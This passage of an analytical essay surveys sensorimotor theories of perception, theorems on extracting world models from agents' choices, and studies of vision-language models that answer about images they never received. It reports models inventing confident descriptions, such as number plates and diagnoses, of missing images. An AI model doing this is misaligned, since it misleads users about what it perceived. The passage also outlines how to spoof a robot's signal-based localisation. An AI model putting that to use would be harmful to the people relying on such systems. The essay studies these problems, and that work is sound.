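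Some of these rules come from the eye. The image on the retina shifts when the eye turns, expands when the body moves forward and goes blank during a blink. None of this happens to sounds. Other rules come from the object. For example, a round coin projects an ellipse when it is tilted, and moving the eye along a straight line leaves the stimulation unchanged if the line is long enough. The rule for straight lines would hold even if the nerve fibres from the eye were scrambled, so a brain could use it to detect straightness without first reconstructing an accurate picture.

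A perceiver must have mastered these rules as well as being subject to them. O'Regan and Noë compare a working missile guidance system with a broken one. In both, the camera registers the target's image moving right when the missile turns left, but only the working system uses such changes to follow the target. The mastery is practical, like being able to ride a bicycle, and few people could state the rules. O'Regan and Noë say that full visual awareness also requires using this skill in thinking and planning.

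Lewis's account of seeing also includes the experiences that other scenes would have caused. In the sensorimotor theory, the perceiver's own movements cause many of the relevant changes. If the theory is right, someone who watches how an animal moves to get a better view, and what it does with that view, is observing part of its perception. For example, Pfungst reports that, as far as he could tell, the horse Hans never looked at the objects he was supposed to count or the words he was supposed to read. But Hans strained to keep the questioner in sight, and turned his head or backed up to do it.

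Ned Block, whose lookup table appeared earlier, objects with the case of someone who is paralysed and almost blind. The rules linking this person's movements to their visual input would be so simple that a laptop could store them, yet nobody thinks the laptop would see. O'Regan and Noë reply that storing the rules isn't mastering them, which a machine without a body could hardly do. The laptop also lacks thought and attention, while the person can still feel the heat of a glowing object as it comes closer.

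That distinguishes the person from the laptop, but it doesn't explain how someone can see while keeping still. O'Regan and Degenaar, in *What is the brain doing in the sensorimotor theory?*, answer that perceiving requires only readiness for the changes that possible movements would bring. A dancer who pauses is still dancing. This is plausible for a brief pause, but with lasting paralysis the readiness must be a fact about the person's nervous system that no movement will ever reveal. A tester would then need another kind of response or a measurement of the brain.

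Dreams raise a similar problem, because a dreamer can seem to see a street when there is no street to explore. O'Regan and Noë point out that blinking has no effect in a dream and say that this gives the impression of something unusual, but many dreamers notice nothing unusual. O'Regan and Degenaar again rely on readiness, because a brain can be prepared for changes that would not occur. But if readiness alone is enough for the experience, I think interaction isn't needed at the time and again becomes evidence for an inner condition.

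A skill must also have causes inside the body. O'Regan and Degenaar accept this but deny that the brain has to store a list of every movement and its result. In their example of colour, the light reflected from a red surface changes greatly under different lamps, but its relation to the lamp's light stays close to a fixed pattern, which a three-by-three matrix can describe. The brain only has to check whether the current changes fit that pattern, and they say the processes that do this enable the skill without representing the matrix. Two systems could still have the same skill and check the pattern in different ways, and watching them use the skill would not show how each one checks it.

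### When a simulation answers every movement

The earlier example of the covered camera depended on the device keeping still. If the device can turn its camera, doing so will reveal an old recording, because the picture won't shift to match the movement. A simulator, however, could measure each turn and draw the correct new view.

LaValle, Center and colleagues (2023), in *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*, describe such deceptions mathematically. One agent, the producer, alters the surroundings of another, the receiver, in order to control what it perceives. At each step k, the world is in some state x, the sensors give a reading y, the receiver's internal state becomes ι and it takes an action u:

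yₖ = h(xₖ), ιₖ = φ(ιₖ₋₁, yₖ), uₖ = π(ιₖ), xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ).

Usually many states of the world give the same reading. Suppose two identical receivers start in the same internal state, one in a real room and the other connected to a simulator that responds to each action with the reading the room would have given. If their first readings match, so do their next internal states and their actions. Their next readings then match too, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The two will never behave differently, however much they explore.

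Deceiving a robot can take much less than a full simulation. Medici, LaValle and Sakçak (2025), in *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents*, model a robot that works out its position from the strength of signals from three towers. The robot assumes that a tower of strength s, at distance d, gives a reading of s/(1 + d²). If it takes the strength to be 100 and the reading is 10, it infers a distance of 3. If the tower is really 7 units away but the producer has raised its strength to 500, the reading is 500/50, which is also 10, so the robot still infers a distance of 3.

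The producer can adjust all three towers as the robot moves, leading it to the wrong place while its internal estimate puts it at its goal. The three inferred distances must always fit a single position, or the robot will have no estimate. Medici and colleagues assume that the producer knows exactly where the robot is and that the robot has no defences against false signals. Related attacks are a practical concern, and Medici and colleagues cite work on feeding false satellite positions to a hostile drone to make it crash.

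A more careful robot could compare each step it takes with the change in its estimated position. That would expose a producer whose estimates didn't match the robot's movements, but not one that shifted every estimate by the same amount in the same direction. Each step would still change the estimate as expected, and the robot would still stop in the wrong place. An independent sensor, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, would help unless the producer could control that too.

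Interaction through a set of sensors shows that a model's outputs depend on whatever feeds those sensors, so it can rule out a timer, a stock answer or a recording. But it can't distinguish a real scene from a simulation that gives the same readings, and neither can a tester who sees only what passes through the same channel.

A tester who can change the scene itself is better placed to find out what causes a system's outputs. Pfungst stood in the courtyard and moved his own head, so he knew what the horse was seeing. Someone who switches a real lamp on or off and sees a device's report change has evidence that the lamp affects the report, even if the signal passes through a live simulation. Researchers who replace or remove the images given to a vision-language model control its input directly, but they need separate evidence to link an image to the scene it shows.

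### Does predicting everything reveal the inside?

Suppose someone could predict everything a system would do, whatever anyone did to it. On one view, they must already have a causal model of its internals, since something has to generate the predictions. An opponent could point out that ordinary drivers are seldom surprised by their cars but couldn't name most of the parts of an engine.

The one-button device supports the opponent on the main point. The learner's three-state machine predicts the light perfectly, but the device might contain a six-state counter that turns the light on at 2 and 5, just as the odd-or-even device could contain a four-state counter. Similarly, a clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing that it works through the protein its designers targeted.

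What further interaction can show depends largely on whether it includes altering the model's internal parts or only changing its inputs. A driver can predict what a car's pedals will do, but probably not what will happen if someone disconnects a particular hose. Anyone who could predict the effect of altering each part, alone and in combination, would know a great deal about the mechanism, and it would be odd to deny that this was knowledge of the internals. Pressing the pedals isn't enough to test such predictions. Pfungst could make the horse Hans tap almost any number he liked and could explain its mistakes, but to study how a horse's eye forms an image, he had to mount the front of one in a metal cylinder and shine a lamp through it.

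## When does success at many goals prove that an agent has a model of its environment?

A taxi driver who can reach any address in a city by a good route must have information about its streets, in whatever form the driver's brain stores it. Several researchers have tried to prove a similar claim about artificial agents: if an agent succeeds at enough different goals, its behaviour alone shows that it has a model of its environment.

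It wasn't obvious that such a theorem would hold. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine can act intelligently by responding directly to what it senses, because the world is its own best model. Developers have since trained capable agents with no built-in model, but nobody knew whether those agents learn one anyway. The term "world model" is also confusing because people use it for learned simulators, video generators and much else, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. The theorem concerns a predictive model, which is information that can be used to work out how likely each action is to lead to each result.

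### Earlier attempts at a proof

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator keeps something within bounds, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the paper proves less than its title states. The proof shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always take the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby count this rule for choosing actions as the model. But the rule could assign the same action to every state, as with a heater that is always on, and it would then carry no information about the environment.

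Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof covers only regulators that are not needlessly complicated. They offer a replacement theorem, under which, whenever an agent can keep things within bounds, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensors change. But the observer supplies this description, and the beliefs may be trivial. For example, if a room always stays within the right temperature range with the heater on, an observer could say that the heater always "believes" the temperature is in that range.

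Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent that keeps performing well through a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Succeeding at the many goals in the 2025 theorem requires less knowledge, because the environment stays the same. Suppose two bulbs always light together because the first powers the second. An agent that only has to get them lit doesn't need to know which powers which, but an agent that has to cope after someone unplugs one of them does.

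### The assumptions and the error bound

Richens and colleagues describe the environment as a *controlled Markov process*. It has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent picks one of at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Pₛₛ′(a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a complete list of these probabilities is enough to simulate the environment.

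A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must reach each sub-goal now, at the next step or eventually. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is three for the robot. An agent is any fixed rule, or *policy*, that maps a goal and the history so far to an action.

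The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(success with this agent) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(success with the best possible agent).

With δ = 0.2, for example, it succeeds at least 80 percent as often as the best possible agent would. The theorem states that the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ₛₛ′(a) of every transition probability, with an error of at most

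|P̂ₛₛ′(a) − Pₛₛ′(a)| ≤ √[ 2Pₛₛ′(a)(1 − Pₛₛ′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

for any n greater than 1. The permitted error shrinks as the agent fails less or manages deeper goals. Even a poor agent must carry accurate information if its goals are deep enough. If it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the bound still guarantees an error of no more than 0.05 for a probability of 0.3 once the depth reaches 1,681.

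### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof is a procedure for extracting the probabilities. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a gate three times in ten, and a tester wants to recover this figure from the robot's choices. The tester sets a goal that the robot can achieve in either of two ways:

- Step left first, then pull the lever ten times, with the gate opening at most k times.
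- Step right first, then pull the lever ten times, with the gate opening more than k times.

The robot has to return to the lever after each pull, but it can always do that, and it cannot affect whether a pull opens the gate. Its only real decision is the first step, which commits it to one alternative.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
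| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Right |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Right |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Right |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Left |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Left |

A perfect agent steps right when k is below 3 and left when k is 3 or more. If k\* is the value at which the choice switches and N is the number of pulls, the tester's estimate is (k\* − ½)/N, which here is 2.5/10, or 0.25. Each pull adds two sub-goals, one for pulling the lever and one for the result, and the first step adds one more, so the depth is 2N + 1, or 21. At that depth the theorem gives an error of at most 0.145. With 100 pulls, the switch comes at k = 30, the estimate is 0.295 and the maximum error falls to 0.046.

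An imperfect agent may choose the worse alternative when the two are close. With δ = 0.2 it must still choose the better one here, because even at k = 2 the worse alternative is only 62 percent as likely to succeed as the better one. With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could range from 0.15 to 0.35.

The tester doesn't have to watch the robot pull the lever, because the first step reveals the choice. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result yields the whole model. The procedure works for any agent that meets the assumptions, however its makers built it, and doesn't require access to the agent's activations.

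The procedure can miss rare events. If the lever opened the gate once in a thousand pulls, the gate would probably stay shut through all 100 pulls. A robot that treated an opening as impossible would then make the same choices as one that had the correct probability. This matters for safety because the events people most want an agent to anticipate are often rare.

The goals are also complicated, since "at most three openings in ten pulls" covers 176 different sequences of results. Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that much simpler choices are enough. The tester asks the agent to choose between one run of openings and one run of failures. With the same lever, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (34.3 percent) to a single opening (30 percent), but prefers the opening to four failures in a row (24.0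 percent). These two choices show that the probability of an opening is between about 0.276 and 0.318. Longer runs narrow the range, and the error falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original bound.

### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tried a similar simplified version on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with goals of depth up to 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced with goals of depth up to 600. The most experienced agents' error was already 0.032 at a depth of 100, so deeper goals barely reduced it. The remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned, so further questioning could not remove it.

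The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's assumption. That is encouraging, because real agents are also likely to do much better at some goals than others. But the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that is already there. It doesn't test whether agents built without a model end up containing one.

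### Agents that look only one step ahead

A companion theorem shows why depth matters. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only results that must come immediately after its action, and always makes the best choice, its choices place no limit on any single transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. Suppose one button lights a lamp 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent of the time. The agent presses the first, but it would do the same if the figures were 20 and 10 percent. It could also do the same if both buttons worked equally well, since either choice would then be optimal.

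Its choices can still carry some information about the environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that maximises a single fixed reward and chooses its action from the current state alone. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, learning the optimal policy provides exactly n log m bits about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. Each of the mⁿ possible policies is optimal in an equal share of the environments, because relabelling the actions in each state turns the environments where one policy is optimal into those where another is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore rules out all but 1/mⁿ of the environments.

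For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. Such an environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy for one reward leaves most of the detail undetermined. The result also holds for an agent that maximises only its next reward, provided it might start in any state. This is consistent with the companion theorem, because the 46 bits concern which actions are better than others and needn't determine how likely any particular outcome is.

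### What "contains" means

The proof establishes that someone with access to all the agent's choices could calculate the probabilities from them. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model, for instance to plan. However, the paper is titled *General agents need world models* in the conference proceedings and *General agents contain world models* in the other version, and both titles suggest that the model is a distinct thing inside the agent.

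An agent that is only a table of actions would make every choice in the extraction procedure correctly, so the tester would recover an accurate model from it. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a result. If the tester offers 100 choices for each, the table needs 200,000 first steps, plus 400 entries for getting from any state to any other. It would fit in a small file, unlike Block's table of conversations, which would be larger than the universe. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table for all of them would be enormous, but the proof needs only the small set used in the extraction procedure.

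No entry in the table stores the lever's probability of 0.3, which is implied only by the point where the entries change from "right" to "left". An engineer could tell the table from an agent that stores 0.3 and calculates its choices from it, but only by altering its internals. Changing the stored number to 0.6 would move the switch from 3 to 6 for ten pulls and from 30 to 60 for a hundred, whereas changing one entry in the table would alter only that choice. The theorem applies equally to both agents, so a tester can't use it to tell which one they have.

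Richens and colleagues also argue that, because a neural network's policy depends on its activations, a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations. I think this conclusion is too strong. When a network makes one choice, its activations need to determine only that choice, just as the table needs to supply only one entry. The network must contain the information behind all its choices, but that information could be spread through its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, without ever appearing as a whole in the activations.

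The paper also says that the agent must have "learned" its model, although the proof assumes only that the agent succeeds. A table filled in at random could meet that assumption by luck, though this is extremely unlikely with 200,000 entries. More plausibly, an engineer who had measured the lever could write a table that meets it. The agent's information would then have come from the engineer, just as the timer device's information came from whoever set it to the lamp's usual hours. The theorem therefore shows that the policy carries information about the environment, but not that the agent got this information through its own contact with the environment, or that a single internal state holds the information and produces the choices.

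Failure also doesn't show that an agent has no model. An agent could have excellent information but plan badly with it, so you couldn't tell from its choices what it had learned. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that other methods, such as probing, may succeed in such cases where theirs fails.

### How to check that the agent is competent

The extracted model is accurate only if the agent is competent, which a tester may find hard to establish. When k is 3, even a perfect agent fails 35 percent of the time. A tester who doesn't know how the lever behaves can't tell whether a failure was due to bad luck or a bad choice. They could try both alternatives many times and compare the results, but that would measure the lever directly.

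If the robot switches at k = 7 instead of 3, it might be a good agent in an environment where the lever opens the gate seven times in ten, or a bad one where the lever opens it three times in ten. Its choices would be the same in both cases. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same choices would have been good. Richens and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent acts well according to its own model, which presupposes that it has one. The procedure then recovers the agent's estimates of the probabilities, whether or not they are right.

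Lu and colleagues also show that the original assumption is harder to meet than it looks. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses from the current state and goal alone, no limit below 1 on its failure rate holds at every goal depth, because small shortfalls compound. An agent that does 99 percent as well as possible at each of 100 successive sub-goals does only about 37 percent as well as possible overall. Setting ever deeper goals is therefore not guaranteed to make the recovered model as accurate as we like.

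Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. They use goals whose best chance of success depends on a single transition probability, and they keep only the transitions for which the agent's choices fit the true value. For 100 tries, this guarantees an error of no more than 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier bound. The method shows where the agent is reliable, but it can't uncover unknown facts about the environment, because the auditor has to know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. In a maze with 625 positions, an agent consistently found a key and opened a door when they put both at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

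### Chance and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that make no random choices. Cifuentes extends it to agents that do, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is there because an agent could choose between "at most k" and "more than k" by tossing a fair coin. It would succeed exactly half the time whatever the lever's probability, and so at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices would carry no information about the lever.

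Richens and colleagues also left open what happens when an agent can't see the whole state of its environment. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can't tell when it has reached the lever or achieved its goal, but it can still succeed because the goals refer to the real states and have no time limit. After its first step, it can act at random until it has happened to reach and pull the lever as many times as the goal requires. It has to get only the first step right, and for that it needs the lever's probability but no ability to perceive anything.

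The result changes if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal with no information about the environment, because its actions wouldn't affect what it saw. Cifuentes leaves open how much a tester could recover when only some states look the same. The original theorem assumes that the agent observes the true state, so the problem doesn't arise.

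## Do vision-language models use the images they describe?

A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can sometimes pass a test about pictures without using them. Usually, a vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model receives these along with the question. The language model has already learned from large amounts of text what such pictures tend to show. Researchers call this knowledge its *language prior*.

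The simplest way to test whether an answer comes from the picture or from the model's prior is to remove the picture. Mohammad Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University did this in 2026 and found that leading models readily described pictures they had not been given, a behaviour the researchers called a *mirage*. When such a description is correct by chance, it resembles a veridical hallucination.

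### Questions without pictures

The Stanford researchers wrote 200 questions that presuppose a picture, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" They sent the questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged the replies. Any reply that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage.

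Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and both cited anatomical details. In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, and its answers leaned towards serious disease.

The mirage rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It rose in nearly all the models when the prompt told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, and also when a line said that the message had one attachment. Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps until the researchers added the attachment line. A mirage rate therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the interface together.

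The researchers also removed the images from established benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models on a microscopy test (MicroVQA), a medical test (MedXpertQA-MM) and a college-level test (MMMU-Pro). The last column covers only the questions left after the filtering described below.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, after filtering |
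|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
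| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 72.8 |

Guessing at random among five options would get 20 percent right, so luck accounts for some of the image-free scores. But the scores are well above 20 percent, even on MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve. The researchers write that for every model on every benchmark, the score without images was higher than the gain from adding them. The table has two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained about 37 points from the images on MicroVQA and 40 on MedXpertQA-MM.

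Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, beat all the leading multimodal models and human radiologists on held-out questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. It had been trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers, without the X-rays. This shows that many of the answers can be predicted from the wording of the questions. The model's higher score doesn't show greater knowledge of radiology, because its training exposed it to patterns specific to the benchmark, which the radiologists presumably had not studied.

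In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess. It scored lower on all three benchmarks than when nobody mentioned the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. The researchers suggest that a model behaving as though it has an image uses cues that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but the new prompt also asked the model to write a reason for its choice, which could have affected its scores. Either way, asking models to guess can underestimate how many questions they can answer without the image.

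The researchers' filter, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. With the three models in the table, it removed about three quarters of each benchmark. Many of those questions may have needed the image, however. If three models chose independently and at random among five options, the chance that at least one of them would be right is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49,

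so the filter would discard about half of a perfectly sound test. It also tends to keep questions on which the models' usual guesses are wrong. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent on the filtered MicroVQA, which is less than random choice among five options would give. The researchers themselves warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures.

### What removing the image can show

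A model that still answers correctly after the image is removed didn't need the image, but it may still have used the image when it was there. Suppose a question hints at a broken wrist and the X-ray shows one. The model may read the fracture from the X-ray when it's available and fall back on the hint when it isn't.

An answer that changes when the image is removed is also ambiguous. The image's presence made a difference, but the model may have used only the fact that it was an X-ray of a child's hand, or may have declined to answer without an image. A better test is to replace the image with another of the same kind for which the right answer is different.

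Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define grounding as the average difference between the probabilities a model gives its answers with one image and with another that could have accompanied the same question. This measure is zero only if the image never affects the answer. A score above zero shows that something in the image affects the answer, but not that the relevant detail does.

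They also calculate how strongly ordinary training favours a model that looks. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. Training penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability, and the best model that ignores images has an average penalty higher than the best model overall by exactly

I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the training photographs show a lamp that is lit 90 percent of the time, and the question is always whether it is on. Ignoring the photographs costs 0.47 bits per question. If the lamp is lit 99 percent of the time, ignoring them costs only 0.08 bits. Ahmed and colleagues say that the training loss "cannot identify grounding", which is strictly true only when the difference is zero. Otherwise training does favour looking, but the incentive is weak wherever the question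 nearly gives away the answer.

Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns what to do with them. Ahmed and colleagues propose that it answers as if it had been given the picture most likely to accompany the question. This would explain why imaginary scans tend to show disease, since people mostly collect medical images that show something noteworthy. But Ahmed and colleagues assume that the model does this and have not observed it.

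### Prompts, judges and newer models

Some tests leave a model little room to say that an image is missing. The benchmark prompts in the Stanford study told models that they must choose exactly one option. *Detect Before You Leap*, a 2026 paper on catching mirages, uses a basic prompt that asks for the option letter only, then has a judge check whether the reply mentions a missing image. The paper calls this prompt realistic because users seldom ask a model to check its input. But a model that obeys the prompt has to answer with a letter whether or not it has noticed the problem. The Stanford researchers' own 200 questions avoid this because they don't limit the reply.

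A judge that reads only the reply also can't tell whether the reply matches the image, which matters when a test uses the wrong image instead of none. If someone asks about a fracture but attaches a photograph of a cat, a reply that confidently describes the cat is grounded in the image. Ahmed and colleagues therefore gave their judge a description of the image the model had received. They tested ten open models with blank images, wrong images of the right kind and wrong images of another kind. The models produced mirages in 45 to 88 percent of these cases. Judging the replies alone gave the same overall pattern, so the simpler method doesn't seem to have created the effect.

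Further training to refuse in such cases cut the mirage rate to between 3 and 18 percent. Mirages disappeared for blank images, and most of those that remained involved an incorrect image of the same kind as the correct one. That makes sense, because a model can recognise a black rectangle without reading any detail. In four runs with one model, the training also led the model to decline between 3.5 and 25 percent of questions that came with the correct image.

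Newer models still answer questions when the images are missing. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,116 questions about laboratory results that experts had checked required their images. Removing the images lowered every model's accuracy, by 14.5 percentage points on average, from roughly 36 percent to 21. Models said that the visual evidence was missing and withheld an answer in only 9.2 percent of cases. Han and colleagues note that their prompt asked for an answer, so this low figure doesn't prove that the models failed to notice. The drop in accuracy is firmer evidence, and it shows that all 28 models made some use of the images.

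*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses visual tasks such as counting faces. GPT-5.5 solved only 2 of 85 tasks when it received the questions without the images, and it did no better with the images at the same minimal reasoning effort. At its highest effort it solved 9, while people averaged 96 percent. A low score without images therefore shows that the answers are hard to guess from the questions, but only a higher score with images would show that the model used them.

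### When the picture contradicts the prior

Pictures of unusual things can show whether a model's answer comes from the image or from what it learned in training, because the two lead to different answers. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, collected 4,500 such pictures. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what he wrote, most of the leading models they tested answered 114.

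Models don't all have the same expectations, so Ma and colleagues first asked each model every question without the picture. They excluded the questions it got right, then counted how often it repeated its wrong answer when shown the picture. GPT-5.5 repeated its answer 26 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 30 percent, and the smallest open model 72 percent. With the picture, GPT-5.5 answered about 70 percent of these questions correctly, so more than four fifths of its remaining errors repeated its earlier answers. If it had misread the pictures at random, about a third of those errors would have matched its earlier answers, since each question had three wrong options.

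In the paper's overall figures, larger models mostly repeated their earlier answers less often, although the paper says that this tendency does not improve with scale. In five of six open model families, the rate fell with every increase in model size. In the sixth, it fell at every step except between the two largest models, which were level. The paper's claim fits certain categories of question better. Asking one model to reason step by step raised its rate from 43 to 48 percent.

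*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models keep their usual answer to a classic visual illusion even after someone alters the picture to make that answer wrong. High accuracy on the original illusions may therefore reflect memory.

With simple colours, models can make the opposite error. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed five open models 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour each object was in the picture and what colour it usually is. The models nearly always reported the colour in the picture correctly. But when asked about the usual colour, they gave it only 18 to 56 percent of the time, and mostly named the colour in the picture. With ordinary pictures, they answered the same question correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

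Recolouring the strawberry in the picture changes the model's answer from "red" to "blue", which is good behavioural evidence that the picture's colour causes the answer. Consistent with this, Ma and colleagues found that pictures overcame the model's prior expectations most easily for physical properties and least easily for science and mathematics. Whether a model uses its image depends on the question, so a single verdict for the whole model would be misleading.

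### Where sight and memory compete

Lietzow and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that determine which of the two colours the model names, concentrating on *attention heads*, components that gather information from different places in the input. For each recoloured picture, they ran the model once with each question and copied a head's output from one run into the other, a form of activation patching. If copying from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed "red" to "blue", the head carried information that affected the answer.

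Only 2.5 to 4.8 percent of heads stood out, mostly in the second half of the network. The researchers then simultaneously zeroed the outputs of all the heads that promoted the switch. This changed the answer from the remembered colour to the visible one in 68 to 96 percent of cases when the question was about the usual colour, but changed the answer in at most 7.5 percent of cases when the question was about the colour in the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to override it with stored knowledge.

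The experiment shows that the heads matter for answering "red". It is less clear that they weigh the picture against learned knowledge, because only the question changed and they might be responding to the word "usually". The researchers acknowledge this and ran a check that changed the picture and kept the question the same. Removing the heads found by that check altered up to 41 percent of answers about the visible colour, so the default is less robust than the main result suggests. The asymmetry also appeared with other oddities, such as a cube-shaped watermelon, but there were only 17 to 33 examples per model, and the difference was not statistically significant in one of the five models. All the models were small, with 3 to 10 billion parameters.

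Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, also place the influence of vision fairly late. They ran ten models with and without each image and compared the activations layer by layer. In every model, the activations from the two runs moved much further apart after a certain layer on questions that depended on the image. But they classed a question as dependent on the image if removing the image changed the model's answer. The activations just before two different answers have to differ, so some of the late separation follows from how they sorted the questions.

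### Is a mirage one thing or two?

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) ask whether activations can reveal a mirage even when the model has an image. To train their probes, they labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't tell without the image. They excluded cases where the model confidently gave different answers with and without the image. To keep the topic from predicting the label, they reworded each question four times and looked for pairs about the same image in which one wording produced a mirage-like answer and the other did not.

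On radiology questions, simple probes trained on these pairs identified the label correctly 75 percent of the time in a small model, Ovis2.5-2B, and 72 percent of the time in Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the answers was right 62 and 59 percent of the time, so the activations held information that those words didn't easily reveal. Probes given the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 97 and 96 percent. Those scores are less impressive than they look, because the labels also came from comparing what the model did with and without the image.

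The labels also assume that if the model gives the same answer without the image, it wasn't using the image to produce that answer. As with the X-ray of the wrist, that assumption would be wrong if the model used the image when it was available and relied on the text only when it wasn't. The probes may therefore detect that the question could be answered from its text, rather than that the model ignored the image.

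Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers directly from patterns in text. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers as if it had seen it. Their main evidence is a difference between benchmarks. Mirages were easiest to detect on the radiology questions, where 98 percent of the mirage-like examples involved questions that another model classified as impossible to answer without the image. On the other two benchmarks, the figure was between 50 and 58 percent. On average, the small model was also slightly less confident of the correct answer when given the text of the radiology questions than when given a prompt with no real question.

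Ben-Levi and colleagues reason that if the text didn't help, the model must have drawn on something visual. I don't think this follows. Many of the radiology questions call for a yes or no, and a model that habitually answers "no" would give the same reply whether or not it received the image, using neither the text nor an inner picture. The researchers call their account a hypothesis and say that testing it will require interventions. For example, one could look for activations that seem to represent a tumour in a scan the model never received, change them to represent a healthy lung, and see whether the diagnosis changed.

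### When the model has the information but doesn't use it

A model can also fail like the decoy device, whose working camera doesn't affect its report. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that models often answered incorrectly when asked whether two nearby circles in a simple drawing overlapped, although a probe could recover the correct answer from their vision encoders.

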